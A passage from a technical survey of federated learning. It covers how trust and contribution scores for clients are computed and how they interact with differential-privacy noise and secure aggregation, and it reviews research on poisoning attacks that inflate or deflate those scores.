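*Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (2019) applies this method to phones, weighting recent interactions more heavily than old ones and good interactions more heavily than bad ones. Servers can also exchange opinions, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives a rule for discounting them. The receiving server multiplies the belief and disbelief by its own belief in the source and assigns the rest to uncertainty. If its belief in the source is 0.5, an opinion of (0.8, 0.1,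 0.1) becomes (0.4, 0.05, 0.55).

Methods that count good and bad interactions need a rule for deciding which are good. In *Hire When You Need to* (2023), an interaction is good if the client's model scores at least as well as the federation's previous model. A hospital that trains only on rare cases could fail that test in every round, and subjective logic would then give it a bad reputation with very little uncertainty.

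### What secure aggregation rules out

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, so it rules out most of these scores.

| Score | What the server needs | Under secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance or cosine to other clients | Each update | Ruled out |
| FLTrust | Each update and a clean root dataset | Ruled out |
| Zeno | Each update and representative test data | Ruled out |
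| Leave-one-out | Each update and a test set | Possible only if clients score themselves |
| Shapley value, including GTG-Shapley | Each update and a test set | Ruled out |
| FoolsGold | Each client's updates, summed over time, but no data | Ruled out |
| Reputation from whole rounds | A list of who took part and the clients' own loss reports | Possible |

A history built on any of the single-update scores has the same requirements as the score itself.

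Leave-one-out scores can still be computed because a client knows its own update and can subtract it from the published model. The server has to share the test set, and the client then reports its own score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose an alternative called Everybody-Else, which scores a client using only the other clients' reports. Each reporting client measures how much the full model improves on a model with only the reporting client's update, and how much a model without that update improves on the starting model. The client being scored contributes to all of these improvements, while each of the others is missing from some. In tests on medical images and CIFAR-10, Everybody-Else produced rankings closer to the Shapley rankings than leave-one-out did. However, the scores are shares of a fixed total, so a client that under-reports lowers everyone else's score and raises its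 own share.

Assumpcao and Villas score clients by the rounds they train in, rather than by their individual updates. Clients report the shared model's loss on their own data, and a round counts as bad if the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model. After a bad round, the server restores the earlier model and lowers the reputation of everyone who trained in that round. The generous recovery factor helps honest clients regain reputation in later rounds, while a persistent attacker keeps losing it by taking part in more bad rounds.

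### The aggregation rule changes the scores

Most contribution scores were designed for plain averaging. Pejo and colleagues tested how these scores behave under other aggregation rules before introducing any attacker that targets the scores. They trained on CIFAR-10 with five clients, repeated each experiment ten times and scaled the scores to add up to 1. In one experiment, the share of randomly assigned labels ranged from 0% for one client to 100% for another.

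| Share of random labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, plain averaging | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| ADP, Krum | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| GTG-Shapley, plain averaging | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| GTG-Shapley, Krum | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.203 |

ADP ranked the clients correctly under plain averaging, but under Krum it gave the highest scores to the two clients with the worst labels. Krum uses a single client's update as the shared update, and Pejo and colleagues suspect that it had trouble selecting one when nearly every client had bad labels. If it chose a noisy client's update, the other noisy clients would have looked well aligned with the shared update.

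GTG-Shapley scores did not reflect the amount of label noise under either aggregation rule. With plain averaging, the client with 75% random labels had the highest score. The scores also varied between runs by about as much as they differed between clients, with standard deviations of 0.025 to 0.057. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues, who tested how closely GTG-Shapley approximates the true Shapley value. An estimate can be close to that value even if the value is a poor guide to data quality.

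Other effects of the aggregation rule were smaller. When one client held 51% of the data, ADP scored it 0.556 under plain averaging and under two rules designed for uneven data, while its GTG-Shapley score ranged from 0.187 to 0.215. Statistical tests detected shifts in most of the ADP scores but in almost none of the GTG-Shapley scores. Many of the ADP shifts were tiny. The reversal under Krum is therefore the strongest evidence that the aggregation rule matters.

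In another experiment, one client flipped its labels. ADP gave that client the lowest score under every aggregation rule. GTG-Shapley gave it 0.192 under plain averaging and 0.210 under Zeno, the highest score of the five, though the difference is well within the variation between runs. Pejo and colleagues explain that a robust rule can suppress a bad update so much that the client no longer appears harmful.

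*FedRandom* (2026) reports that no aggregation strategy consistently gives the most accurate contribution scores, and treats the scores from different strategies as noisy samples of one underlying value. It also points out that when a server has to choose one method, the client with the lowest reward will have grounds to call the choice unfair.

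## Setting a contributor's privacy budget from a trust score

A server that scores its clients usually uses the scores to weight their updates or exclude some of them. A few systems also use the scores to decide how much privacy noise each client adds. The most direct example is the money-laundering detection system in *DPxFin* (Kanagavelu, Nepal and colleagues, 2026), where the clients are banks and a bank that looks reliable adds less noise in the next round.

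### How DPxFin sets the noise

1. Each bank trains on its own transactions, clips its update to length C and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC. In the first round, every bank uses the same σ.
2. The server averages the noisy updates into a provisional model and measures the distance dᵢ between this model and bank i's.
3. Bank i's score is 1 − dᵢ/d_max, where d_max is the largest distance. The server rescales the scores to add up to 1.
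4. The server ranks the banks by score. The top 30% get a noise factor λ of 0.2, the next 20% get 0.5 and the rest get 1.0.
5. The server averages the updates again, weighted by score, and sends out the new model and the factors. In the next round, bank i uses λᵢσ instead of σ.

The paper calls the score a reputation, although its formula uses only the latest round. The most distant bank always scores 0, so its update has no weight in the new model, and a system with five banks ignores one of them every round. The tiers are also quotas, so about half the banks add full noise even if all are honest.

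### What the most trusted banks give up

The Gaussian guarantee that Gomez and colleagues recommend has one parameter, μ, which is the distance in standard deviations between the two bell curves an attacker must tell apart. For a bank in DPxFin, μ = 1/σ in each round.

With σ = 1, μ is 1 for a bank in the lowest tier and 5 for a bank in the top tier. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether a bank's data went into an update can guess correctly at most 69% of the time at μ = 1 and 99.4% at μ = 5.

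Over several rounds, the squares of the per-round μ values add up, so the total μ is √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …). The table converts this total to ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column covers a first round at full noise and nine more rounds in the same tier.

| Noise factor | μ per round | ε for one round | ε after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 4.4 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 33 | 176 |

Even the lowest tier has a weak guarantee after ten rounds, and the top tier has practically none. These figures assume that the protected unit is a bank's whole update, as in the paper's equations. In its pseudocode, each bank instead runs DP-SGD, which protects single transactions. The ε would then depend on the sampling rate and the number of local steps, but a fivefold cut in noise would still weaken the guarantee considerably. Kanagavelu and colleagues report σ without an ε or a δ, so a bank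 could not tell its customers what protection they have.

### What the experiments measured

The data are about 5 million simulated transactions from IBM, of which around 5,000 are money laundering. To balance the classes, Kanagavelu and colleagues generated extra laundering examples until they had over 7.5 million records, then set aside a fifth for testing. About a third of the test records must therefore be laundering cases, nearly all of them synthetic, compared with one in a thousand in the original data. The table gives accuracy on that test set, with σ = 1 in both private columns.

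| Banks | Data | No noise | Same noise for all | DPxFin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Similar | 94% | 89% | 91% |
| 10 | Similar | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| 15 | Similar | 93% | 88% | 89% |
| 5 | Non-IID | 94% | 87% | 89% |
| 10 | Non-IID | 93% | 88% | 90% |
| 15 | Non-IID | 92% | 90% | 91% |

DPxFin gained one or two points over fixed noise here, and about three at most when the banks tested the model on their own data during training. But the comparison favours DPxFin, because half its banks add less noise than any bank in the fixed-noise system. In a plain average of ten updates, its tiers reduce the noise variance by 44%, and giving every bank σ = 0.75 would achieve the same reduction without any scores. The experiments did not include that baseline, or one that assigned the tiers at random, so the gain may come from adding less noise overall rather than from choosing the right banks.

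The privacy test used TabLeak, an attack that reconstructs rows of a table from updates. Its accuracy fell from 92.9% without noise to 58.5% with DPxFin. Kanagavelu and colleagues did not run the attack against fixed noise, which would probably have protected the banks at least as well. They also give no separate figure for the top tier, where the risk is greatest. They write that the system makes training more robust to malicious updates, but did not test it with poisoned data or updates.

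### The argument for score-based noise

The case for tying noise to trust depends on four claims:

- The score follows how reliable a client is.
- Reducing the noise on reliable updates improves the model.
- Adding noise to suspect updates limits the harm they do.
- The client accepts the amount of privacy that results.

The claim about accuracy is the best supported, because the experiments with personal sampling and weighting showed that adding less noise to some updates can improve the whole model. This benefit doesn't require a trust score, though, since clients who volunteer for a looser privacy budget also provide it.

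It is much less certain that the score tracks reliability. Distance from an average measures agreement, and *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) states that its own reputation score measures agreement with a consensus, not performance. That system filters out suspicious updates first, whereas DPxFin compares each bank with a plain average that includes any malicious updates. A bank that serves an unusual market would look unreliable. *DBST-FL* also warns that an attacker could gain trust by behaving harmlessly in some rounds and exploit it later.

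### When noise lowers the score

DPxFin calculates each bank's score from updates that already contain noise, so the noise affects the score, which then sets the bank's noise level. The size of this effect can be derived from the equations.

Suppose ten banks train a model with 10,000 parameters, with C = 1 and σ = 1. Each clipped update has length at most 1, but the noise has length about 100. In the first round, the squared distances from the average are all near 9,000 and vary by about 130 in either direction by chance. Differences between the banks' data add less than 4, so the first ranking is almost random.

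In the second round, the three top-ranked banks use a fifth of the noise. Their distance from the average is about 30, compared with 51 for the middle tier and 93 for the bottom five. They rank highest again regardless of their data, and the ranking stays fixed from then on. The bottom five together have between 1% and 2% of the weight in the shared model.

The effect was probably weaker in the experiments, where the banks used a DP-SGD library. DP-SGD averages the noise over a batch, so the banks' data would have had more influence on the distances. But the effect is in the same direction, and the score does not correct for the noise that the server itself assigned.

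Other work supports the link between noise and low scores. *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (2025) derives that the expected error in its reputation scores is proportional to the privacy noise. Tang and colleagues' system treats noise beyond the preset amount as misconduct and lowers the reputation of clients that add it. A client can therefore lose trust just for wanting stricter privacy.

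In DPxFin the factor never exceeds 1, so the server cannot raise the noise above σ. The feedback between noise and score traps a client in the bottom tier, but it does not keep raising the noise. With a formula that raised the noise without limit as the score fell, each increase in noise could lower the score again and so add more noise.

A server could reduce the feedback by subtracting the expected noise contribution from each squared distance. That would require clients to add exactly the noise they were told to add. With the numbers above, the correction would remove the gap between the tiers but leave a random spread of about 130 around a signal of less than 4.

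### Noise as a restraint on suspects

Kanagavelu and colleagues require banks with low trust scores to add more noise, partly to protect the model from those banks. But each bank adds its own noise, so an attacker can leave it out. In that case, only the honest banks in the bottom tier add the extra noise.

An attacker that adds the noise to its updates still keeps most of its influence. Gaussian noise averages to zero, so it doesn't cancel a harmful bias in those updates, and over many rounds the bias accumulates faster than the noise. The noise also makes the shared model worse.

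Reducing the client's weight limits the harm more directly. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), all clients use the same noise multiplier, and the server weights each one in proportion to its number of records times its reputation. A client with a reputation of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one with the same amount of data and a reputation of 0.1, and neither loses any privacy. Because the noise is fixed, the system can also report a guarantee in advance. With σ = 1.1, records at the most frequently selected client have ε = 14.7 and δ = 10⁻⁵ after 100 rounds. This ε is above the range that Ponomareva and colleagues call reasonable, but clients can at least see it before deciding whether to take part. *FLARE* (2025) also calculates reputations from noisy updates and uses them only as weights.

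Adding extra noise to suspects' updates is also a problem if clients rely on one another's noise for protection. In a plain average with DPxFin's tiers, the least trusted half of the clients supplies 89% of the noise variance. Because clients can subtract their own noise, *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) requires the honest clients' noise to be enough on its own. A system that assigns most of the noise to suspects instead makes privacy depend mainly on the clients it trusts least.

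### Who accepts the lower noise

Kaiser and colleagues use a definition in which each person chooses εᵢ beforehand. In DPxFin, the server decides for each bank by sending it a noise factor. A bank that behaves well is rewarded with less noise, which weakens its customers' privacy, while a suspected attacker gets the strongest privacy available.

The server's operator also has a conflict of interest. The server receives each bank's update separately, so the noise is the bank's only protection against the operator, but the server decides how much noise the bank adds. An operator who wanted to examine one bank's data could send that bank a factor of 0.2, and the bank could not check the ranking without seeing the others' distances. The operator could therefore change the formal guarantee itself, whereas the central party in the attack that Kaiser and colleagues tested had to stay within each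 person's agreed ε.

A contributor can also trust other parties. In *Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs* (2024), each party trusts a known set of others with its data, and the guarantee limits what everyone outside that set can learn about its data. A bank that trusts a sister company needs no protection from it, and the two can together add less noise than they would separately. The bank has a reason to accept less noise when it trusts the other party, but not just because a server trusts the bank.

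### Other rules for setting noise

Several recent systems adjust noise by something close to a trust score. *AdaCOS* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity to adjust how many parameters clients upload. According to a summary of the paper, clients that agree with the consensus may upload more and add less noise, while clients that diverge upload less and get stronger protection. On three image datasets, accuracy was on average 3.6% higher than with a fixed upload quota. The local budget was ε = 4,000, which puts no practical limit on what a client's whole update reveals, so the protection has to come mainly from a shuffler, a separate party that mixes the clients' messages before the server sees them.

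*A Privacy-Preserving Framework for Advertising Personalization Incorporating Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2025) adjusts each client's privacy budget every round according to the client's sample size and contribution weight. Its example starts from a total ε of 2 over 20 rounds. With this adjustment, the people in an advertiser's data can get less privacy when that data is more useful.

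*BCFL-DAI-PUB* (Ramachandra and Vaithiyanathan, 2026) has clients training credit-risk models score one another on accuracy and privacy leakage. These scores feed into each client's reputation, and the rewards include an adaptive privacy budget as well as money. Scoring leakage directly is better than inferring it from distance. But the leakage score measures how well a membership inference attack works on a client's model, and it is hard to see how another client could measure this accurately without that client's training records.

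Some designs separate access from privacy. In a simulation of medical devices, Masad, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A simulation study of differentially private federated learning with zero-trust policy screening*, exclude a device if its trust score is below 0.70 and keep it away from highly sensitive data if the score is below 0.85. The score does not affect ε. Instead, the device multiplies a baseline ε by

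0.4 × computing capacity + 0.3 × battery level + 0.3 × (1 − data sensitivity),

with each quantity scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A fully capable device with a full battery and data of medium sensitivity gets 85% of the baseline, and at a fifth of its battery it gets 61%. Data sensitivity is a sensible reason to tighten a budget, but a patient's need for privacy does not depend on a battery. The ε values between 1.6 and 2.0 are nominal, because Masad and colleagues did not implement the accounting that would confirm them.

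Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, show that a system can set each client's noise according to its privacy risk. Their clients report to regional servers, which pass on only a regional total. Clients in a large region can each add less noise, because an observer above the region sees their updates mixed with many others. At ε = 0.99, this raised accuracy by up to 14.84 points on images and 12.16 on text over uniform noise with the same worst-case guarantee. The gain was zero when all regions were equally exposed, as their theory predicts. The weakness is that the regional server sees the individual updates with their reduced noise.

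### MURIM and the scoring of privacy behaviour

MURIM, Madabushi and colleagues' system for checking whether clients keep to an allowed range of privacy budgets, works in the opposite direction, because a client's apparent compliance affects its trust score and pay. The paper defines a client as unreliable if its budget is below the range, so the system penalises people for taking more privacy than the server permits.

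The server judges compliance by using quartiles to find outliers among the clients' contribution scores. If the lower and upper quartiles are 0.4 and 0.6, for example, and the rule allows 1.5 times their difference on either side, the accepted range is 0.1 to 0.9. A client inside this range gets a privacy score of 1 for the round, one just outside gets 0.5, and one further away gets 0. The server multiplies this score by a similar one for declared computing resources and accumulates the results over time.

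Unusual data can lower a client's contribution score just as extra noise can, so the test may wrongly flag a client for adding too much noise. A client that adds too little may pass easily. The test is therefore better at detecting too much noise than too little, although too little is the greater danger to the people whose records the client holds.

Madabushi and colleagues also compared MURIM with seven other methods under attack. Membership inference succeeded 46.8% of the time against MURIM and 47.1% against plain federated averaging. If half the tested records were members, random guessing would have succeeded 50% of the time, so the attack was too weak to show a privacy benefit. A model-poisoning attack that reversed and enlarged the malicious clients' updates lowered accuracy by 0.87 points with MURIM, slightly less than the 1.29 points with plain averaging, and by 5.92 points with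 ordinary private averaging. The paper offers no formal guarantee that clients will report truthfully or that the system can withstand collusion.

### A ceiling that the contributor chooses

A safer design would let each client set a maximum ε for the whole run before training starts. The server could use its score to request a smaller ε but never a larger one:

εᵢ = the smaller of the client's ceiling and the server's score-based limit.

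A mistaken score, a dishonest server or a successful manipulation could then make the model less accurate, but could not raise the client's privacy loss above the level the client accepted.

Some adaptive methods already have part of this structure. The budget in *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (2025) can only fall from round to round, so the total over 200 rounds is lower than with a fixed budget. *LAPA-based Dynamic Privacy Optimization for Wireless Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) starts from a fixed total and divides what is left according to training progress and differences in the devices' data. *An Adaptive Differential Privacy Method Based on Federated Learning* (2024) allows a larger budget early in training and a smaller one later, on the assumption that later updates reveal more. Kiani and colleagues recommend the reverse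 schedule for accuracy. None of these papers shows that clients would choose sensible ceilings.

The ceiling also removes most of the reason for using the score. A trusted client adds no less noise than it had already accepted, and a suspected one adds more, so the model has more noise than if every client had used its ceiling. The score can then help only by restraining suspected clients, and lowering their weight does that without depending on their cooperation. Most systems would probably do better to let clients choose their own privacy budgets and use the trust score to set their weights.

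A bank might still agree to a range, such as a noise multiplier between 0.5 and 1, and let the server choose within it. Its customers should then judge their privacy by the 0.5 figure, since the server could use it in every round.

### Accounting for budgets that depend on earlier rounds

A score-based budget also makes the total privacy loss harder to calculate. Ordinary composition theorems let an algorithm choose its next computation after seeing earlier results, but they require the privacy parameters to be fixed at the start. In DPxFin, the noise in round 2 depends on the updates from round 1, so nobody knows in advance whether a bank will have μ = 1 or μ = 5. Adding up the values afterwards gives a total that depends on the data.

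The server calculates the noise factor from updates that already contain noise, so the factor reveals nothing beyond the updates themselves. Further processing of a private output cannot weaken its privacy guarantee. If the server calculated the trust score from clean updates, the factor could leak information about the data.

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for parameters that change during a run. A privacy filter stops a computation that would exceed a preset limit, so a ceiling chosen by the client needs a filter. A privacy odometer has no preset limit and gives a running upper bound on the privacy loss so far, as *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) explains.

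For Gaussian noise, the filter can add up the squares of each round's μ and compare the sum with the square of the limit. Suppose a bank sets a limit of μ = 10, so its allowance is 100. A round at full noise uses 1 and a round in the top tier uses 25. After one round at full noise and three in the top tier, the bank has used 76. A fourth round in the top tier would bring the total to 101, so the filter blocks it. The bank could still take part in 24 rounds at full noise, for 28 rounds in all, compared with 100 if it had stayed at full noise throughout. A limit of μ = 10 is already very loose, equivalent to an ε of about 92 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

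Filters reduce accuracy only slightly. *DDUO* (2021) notes that adaptive choices don't worsen the bound when the total is a simple sum of ε values, and only slightly worsen the constants under the tighter standard theorem. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) gives filters that essentially match that theorem and cites other filters for Gaussian guarantees. Odometer bounds have to be somewhat looser because they must hold whenever someone reads them.

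The larger problem arises when a filter removes a contributor. Kaiser and colleagues warn that a model can lose what it learned from records once they drop out of training, which lowers its accuracy. With DPxFin's tiers, banks in the top tier would use up their privacy budgets first, so the server would lose its most trusted banks and continue with the rest.

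## Whether poisoning can manipulate the scores

Most poisoning attacks target the model. When a score determines a client's pay, its weight in the average or its noise level, attackers also have a reason to target the score. A client may want to raise its own score, lower another client's, or keep a good score while it damages the model. A client that raises its own score may make the model more accurate, so a server that monitors only accuracy could miss the manipulation.

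### Raising a score by predicting the average

*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presented the first poisoning attack on contribution scores. The attacker is a client that has poor data but wants a high score, perhaps because a group of banks shares its profits according to the scores. It cannot see the other clients' updates or the server's test data, but it receives the shared model every round, as all clients do. It uses the last few versions to predict the model's next change, then sends that prediction as its own update.

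Predicting the next average works because the shared model already combines everyone's data. An update close to that average agrees with the other clients' updates, so it gets a high cosine score. It also reflects the contributions of clients with good data, so it does well on a test set. The attacker hardly needs to train. On CIFAR-10, a prediction took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for honest training.

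Xu and colleagues tested ACE on three image datasets with ten clients, and always made the client with the lowest honest score the attacker. They used five scoring methods:

- FedSV computes Shapley values from the loss on the server's validation set.
- LOO computes leave-one-out scores from the same loss.
- CFFL measures the accuracy of each client's own model on the validation set.
- GDR estimates Shapley values from cosine similarity.
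- RFFL uses the cosine similarity between a client's update and the combined update.

ACE raised the attacker's score under all five. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 when clients held different amounts of data. Each score is a share of the total. With ten clients, an equal share would be 0.1, and the attacker could rise at most nine places in the ranking.

| Scoring method | Honest score | Score with ACE | Places gained |
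|---|---|---|---|
| FedSV | −0.024 | 0.137 | 8 |
| LOO | −0.136 | 0.174 | 8 |
| CFFL | 0.086 | 0.106 | 8 |
| RFFL | 0.045 | 0.196 | 9 |

The attack was weaker in some settings. When clients held different numbers of classes, the attacker gained only five places under FedSV. In a separate set of 18 tests of CFFL and RFFL with up to 50 clients, the attacker ranked first in 14.

Poisoning did little harm to the shared model's accuracy, which fell by at most 1.4 percentage points compared with honest training. In one case accuracy rose by almost 4 points, probably because the attacker's poor data no longer went into the model.

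A client can also raise its cosine score by lengthening its update, because a longer update pulls the average towards itself. In the four-hospital example, suppose hospital 4 quadruples its update from (0, 4) to (0, 16). The average becomes (3, 4), and hospital 4's cosine rises from 0.32 to 0.80, just above hospital 1's 0.78. Xu and colleagues prove that, under a weighted average, a large enough multiplier lets the attacker score higher than any given client. Clipping limits this, and *FLARE* clips updates partly to prevent it.

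Xu and colleagues tested whether five existing defences could detect the attacker. The server was given the number of malicious clients, which was one out of ten. Picking a client at random each round would find the attacker 10% of the time, but none of the defences found it in more than about 3% of rounds. Four of them, including a version of Krum, look for updates far from the others, but the attacker's update lies near the middle. The fifth, FoolsGold, penalises similarity between clients. It never found the attacker, whose update resembles the average more than it resembles any one client's. A server could instead flag the client whose update is closest to the average, but when there was no attacker it would flag an honest client with typical data.

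None of these tests included privacy noise, so they do not show how well the attack works on a system that adds it.

### Raising a score by training on the test

Pejo and colleagues gave their attacker much more information, including the other clients' updates before the server combines them and the server's validation data. They call this a hypothetical worst case. It could arise if the attacker ran the server and others could verify only the scoring, or if it intercepted the updates on the network.

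One attack is designed to raise the attacker's own score and another to lower a chosen rival's. Both target leave-one-out and GTG-Shapley scores in a group of five clients under plain averaging. The datasets were Adult, which contains census records for predicting income, and Fashion-MNIST. Raising the attacker's own score required the whole validation set, and memory limits restricted that test to Adult. Lowering a rival's score required only 1% to 3% of the validation set.

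The table shows the average size of the change in the targeted score when the attack took place in the third round.

| Aim and dataset | Clients' data | Leave-one-out | GTG-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise own score, census | Similar | 0.0008 | 0.0023 |
| Raise own score, census | Non-IID | 0.0016 | 0.0237 |
| Lower rival's score, census | Similar | 0.0014 | 0.0011 |
| Lower rival's score, census | Non-IID | 0.0275 | 0.0404 |
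| Lower rival's score, Fashion-MNIST | Similar | 0.0628 | 0.2971 |
| Lower rival's score, Fashion-MNIST | Non-IID | 0.0830 | 0.2006 |

When the attacker repeated the self-promotion attack over several rounds, its leave-one-out score rose by 2,120% with similar data and by 3,862% with non-IID data. These percentages are so large because one client among five usually has a leave-one-out score close to zero. The absolute increases were only 0.0037 and 0.0078. The attacker's GTG-Shapley score rose by 236% with similar data and by 39% with non-IID data. The attack clearly works under these assumptions, but the percentages are a poor guide to how much money or influence a client would gain.

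The self-promotion attack can also improve the model. Updates score higher the more they reduce the validation loss, so the attacker maximises its score by finding the update that reduces the loss most. Pejo and colleagues conclude that such a client "does deserve the elevated score", and ask whether this should count as an attack.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on what the score is for. If clients have agreed to pay for lower validation loss, the attacker has delivered it. The other clients may still lose, because the attacker's gain in GTG-Shapley score often came with a fall in theirs, and part of its advantage came from seeing their updates. The validation set also stops being an independent test, since an update fitted to it can perform better there than on new patients or customers. If the server uses the score as evidence of good data or honesty, the score is misleading,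 because the attacker has shown neither.

### Lowering someone else's score

To lower a rival's score, the attacker looks for an update that makes the rival's contribution appear less useful. This goal usually conflicts with improving the model, so Pejo and colleagues limited how much the attack could change the model's loss in one round.

The attack worked best on non-IID data. When clients have similar data, an update that harms one client's score tends to harm the others' too. In that setting, the score changes on the census data were no larger than chance could explain. A client with unusual data is easier to single out, so the clinic that treats a rare disease would be an easier target than a typical hospital. Some scoring methods already rank that clinic low.

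The attack also lowered the attacker's own score, in every case by more than the victim's. Repeating it over many rounds made the model's loss grow without limit, which ordinary monitoring would detect. A client competing for the same reward therefore has little reason to attack, unless it can do so from a second identity whose score it is willing to lose. The GTG-Shapley scores of untargeted clients often rose, so the client's other identity might even benefit.

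Some reputation systems let an attacker harm others with less effort. The system by Assumpcao and Villas penalises everyone who trained in a bad round, so an attacker that could choose its rounds might lower a rival's reputation, but it would take the same penalty itself.

When clients rate one another, an attacker can submit false ratings. In *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems*, Putra, Dedeoglu and colleagues (2021) call false praise ballot-stuffing and false criticism bad-mouthing. One remedy is to compare ratings from unknown clients with those from highly trusted ones, but this fails if the attacker has already earned trust.

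*Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that self-reported scores, such as leave-one-out scores under secure aggregation, have the same weakness. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025), which scores clients in networks without a central server, models attackers who add 0.5 to their own score each round and groups who inflate one another's scores. It measures their success by an inflation factor, which is the attackers' total score with manipulation divided by their total without it. A group whose total rises from 0.2 to 0.5 would have an inflation factor of 2.5.

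### Changing the data after training

Some scoring methods retrain the model on different subsets of the data after the main training. This gives a client a second opportunity to cheat, because the server cannot see which records the client uses in each run. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a client can exploit this without changing the finished model.

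Suppose each client divides its records into blocks, and the server scores a block by retraining without it. If accuracy falls from 90% to 89%, the block is worth one percentage point. But if the client corrupts its remaining records during the retraining, accuracy might fall to 60%, and the block would appear to be worth 30 points. More generally, a client can inflate a block's score by improving the runs that include the block and spoiling those that omit it.

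Zheng and colleagues used three clients to test whether poisoning can manipulate the scores. In ordinary federated learning, the clients hold different records with the same features. In a second setting only the features differ, and in a third both the records and the features differ. Banzhaf and Beta Shapley are variants of the Shapley value that weight groups differently. The table shows how much the attacker's total value rose.

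| Score | Different records | Different features | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As in Pejo and colleagues' tests, the leave-one-out percentages are huge partly because the honest values were so small. Manipulating the Shapley values did more harm to the other clients, because the total is fixed and the attacker's gain lowered their combined value by the same amount. In ordinary federated learning, that value fell by 70%.

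The false scores also led the server to choose worse data. When it trained a model on the two blocks with the highest Shapley values, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.5% after the attack.

Truth-Shapley, the scoring method that Zheng and colleagues propose, removes the incentive to cheat in this way. It computes each client's total only from runs in which every client uses either its whole dataset or none of it. Runs on part of a client's data affect only how its total is divided among its own blocks. Better results in runs with a client's whole dataset can only raise its total, so the client has no reason to spoil them.

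The proof assumes each client believes its real dataset is the best data it has for the model. Given that assumption, the zeros in the table follow from the design, so they are not separate evidence that Truth-Shapley can withstand other attacks. A client whose dataset was poisoned from the start does not fit the assumption. Truth-Shapley also does not address ACE, where the client changes its update during training. GTG-Shapley needs no retraining, but it relies on updates that a client can manipulate, as Pejo and colleagues showed.

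### Keeping a good score while harming the model

A client can damage the model without lowering its own score if the score does not measure that kind of damage. The clearest case is a backdoor, which a leave-one-out or Shapley score would miss because the server's test set normally contains no inputs with the trigger.

An attacker can also do harm while keeping a high cosine score. Suppose a client sends the expected average plus a harmful push at right angles to it. If the push is a tenth as long as the average, the cosine is 0.995. If it is half as long, the cosine is 0.89, still above the 0.84 of the honest hospital 3 in the earlier example. The server therefore cannot set a threshold that excludes this attacker and keeps hospital 3.

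Some scores can also fail to detect cruder attacks. Besides the client with flipped labels, Pejo and colleagues tested one that reversed its gradients. Under plain averaging, its cosine-based ADP score was clearly lower than that of honest clients, at 0.145 against 0.214. Its GTG-Shapley score was 0.184, against about 0.20 for honest clients, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

These attackers did not try to protect their scores, and the ACE attacker raised its score without trying to harm the model. Xu and colleagues also tested a method from earlier backdoor attacks that only enlarges the client's update, and it raised scores less than ACE did. Neither paper measured how much harm a client can add to a high-scoring update before the score drops.

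### Building up trust, then using it

Reputation scores take a client's past rounds into account, so a single good round helps an attacker less. However, *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that an attacker can build up trust and exploit it later. In an on-off attack, a client alternates between good and bad behaviour. Wu and Konstantinidis observe that reputation systems often mistake occasional misconduct for a temporary error.

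Under the exponential average described earlier, a client can attack repeatedly and still have a higher reputation than a newcomer, even if the server recognises every attack. Suppose γ = 0.9, the starting reputation is 0.5, and the server scores each attack 0 and each good round 1. After 20 good rounds, a client has a reputation of 0.94. It can then attack five times in a row and still have 0.55. If it instead attacks in every fifth round, its reputation settles between 0.76 and 0.84. In both cases, its reputation is higher than the 0.34 that the honest hospital 4 had after 20 rounds.

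Putra and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent behaviour. With γ = 0.5, one attack halves a client's reputation, but three good rounds bring it from 0.5 back to 0.94. For attacks to have lasting consequences, the server therefore needs to lower reputation faster than it restores it.

An attacker can also change its behaviour gradually. *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* models clients that first earn a reputation and then slowly add noise to their model parameters, their ratings of other clients, or both. This would be harder to detect for a server that checks for sudden changes.

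### New identities and fake identities

A client with a bad reputation can leave and return under a new identity, which is called whitewashing. In the example with γ = 0.9, a client at 0.1 needs six good rounds to get back to 0.5, the score a new identity starts with. A lower starting score makes whitewashing less attractive, but honest newcomers then need more rounds to earn a good reputation.

The usual remedy for fake accounts is to link each account to a real-world identity. This is practical for hospitals and banks, which have legal identities and usually contracts with one another. It is harder for phones, and identifying their owners may conflict with the purpose of a system meant to protect privacy. Putra and colleagues recommend identity checks only where privacy is not a key requirement.

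Fake identities are most dangerous when the score measures agreement, because they can change the combined update that each client is compared with. Suppose an attacker joins the four hospitals and sends (0, −4) to damage predictions for the rare disease. With one identity, the combined update points along (1, 0), and the attacker's cosine with it is 0. With five identities, the combined update points along (0.6, −0.8). Each fake hospital then has a cosine of 0.80, higher than any real hospital's, and hospital 4's cosine drops to −0.80.

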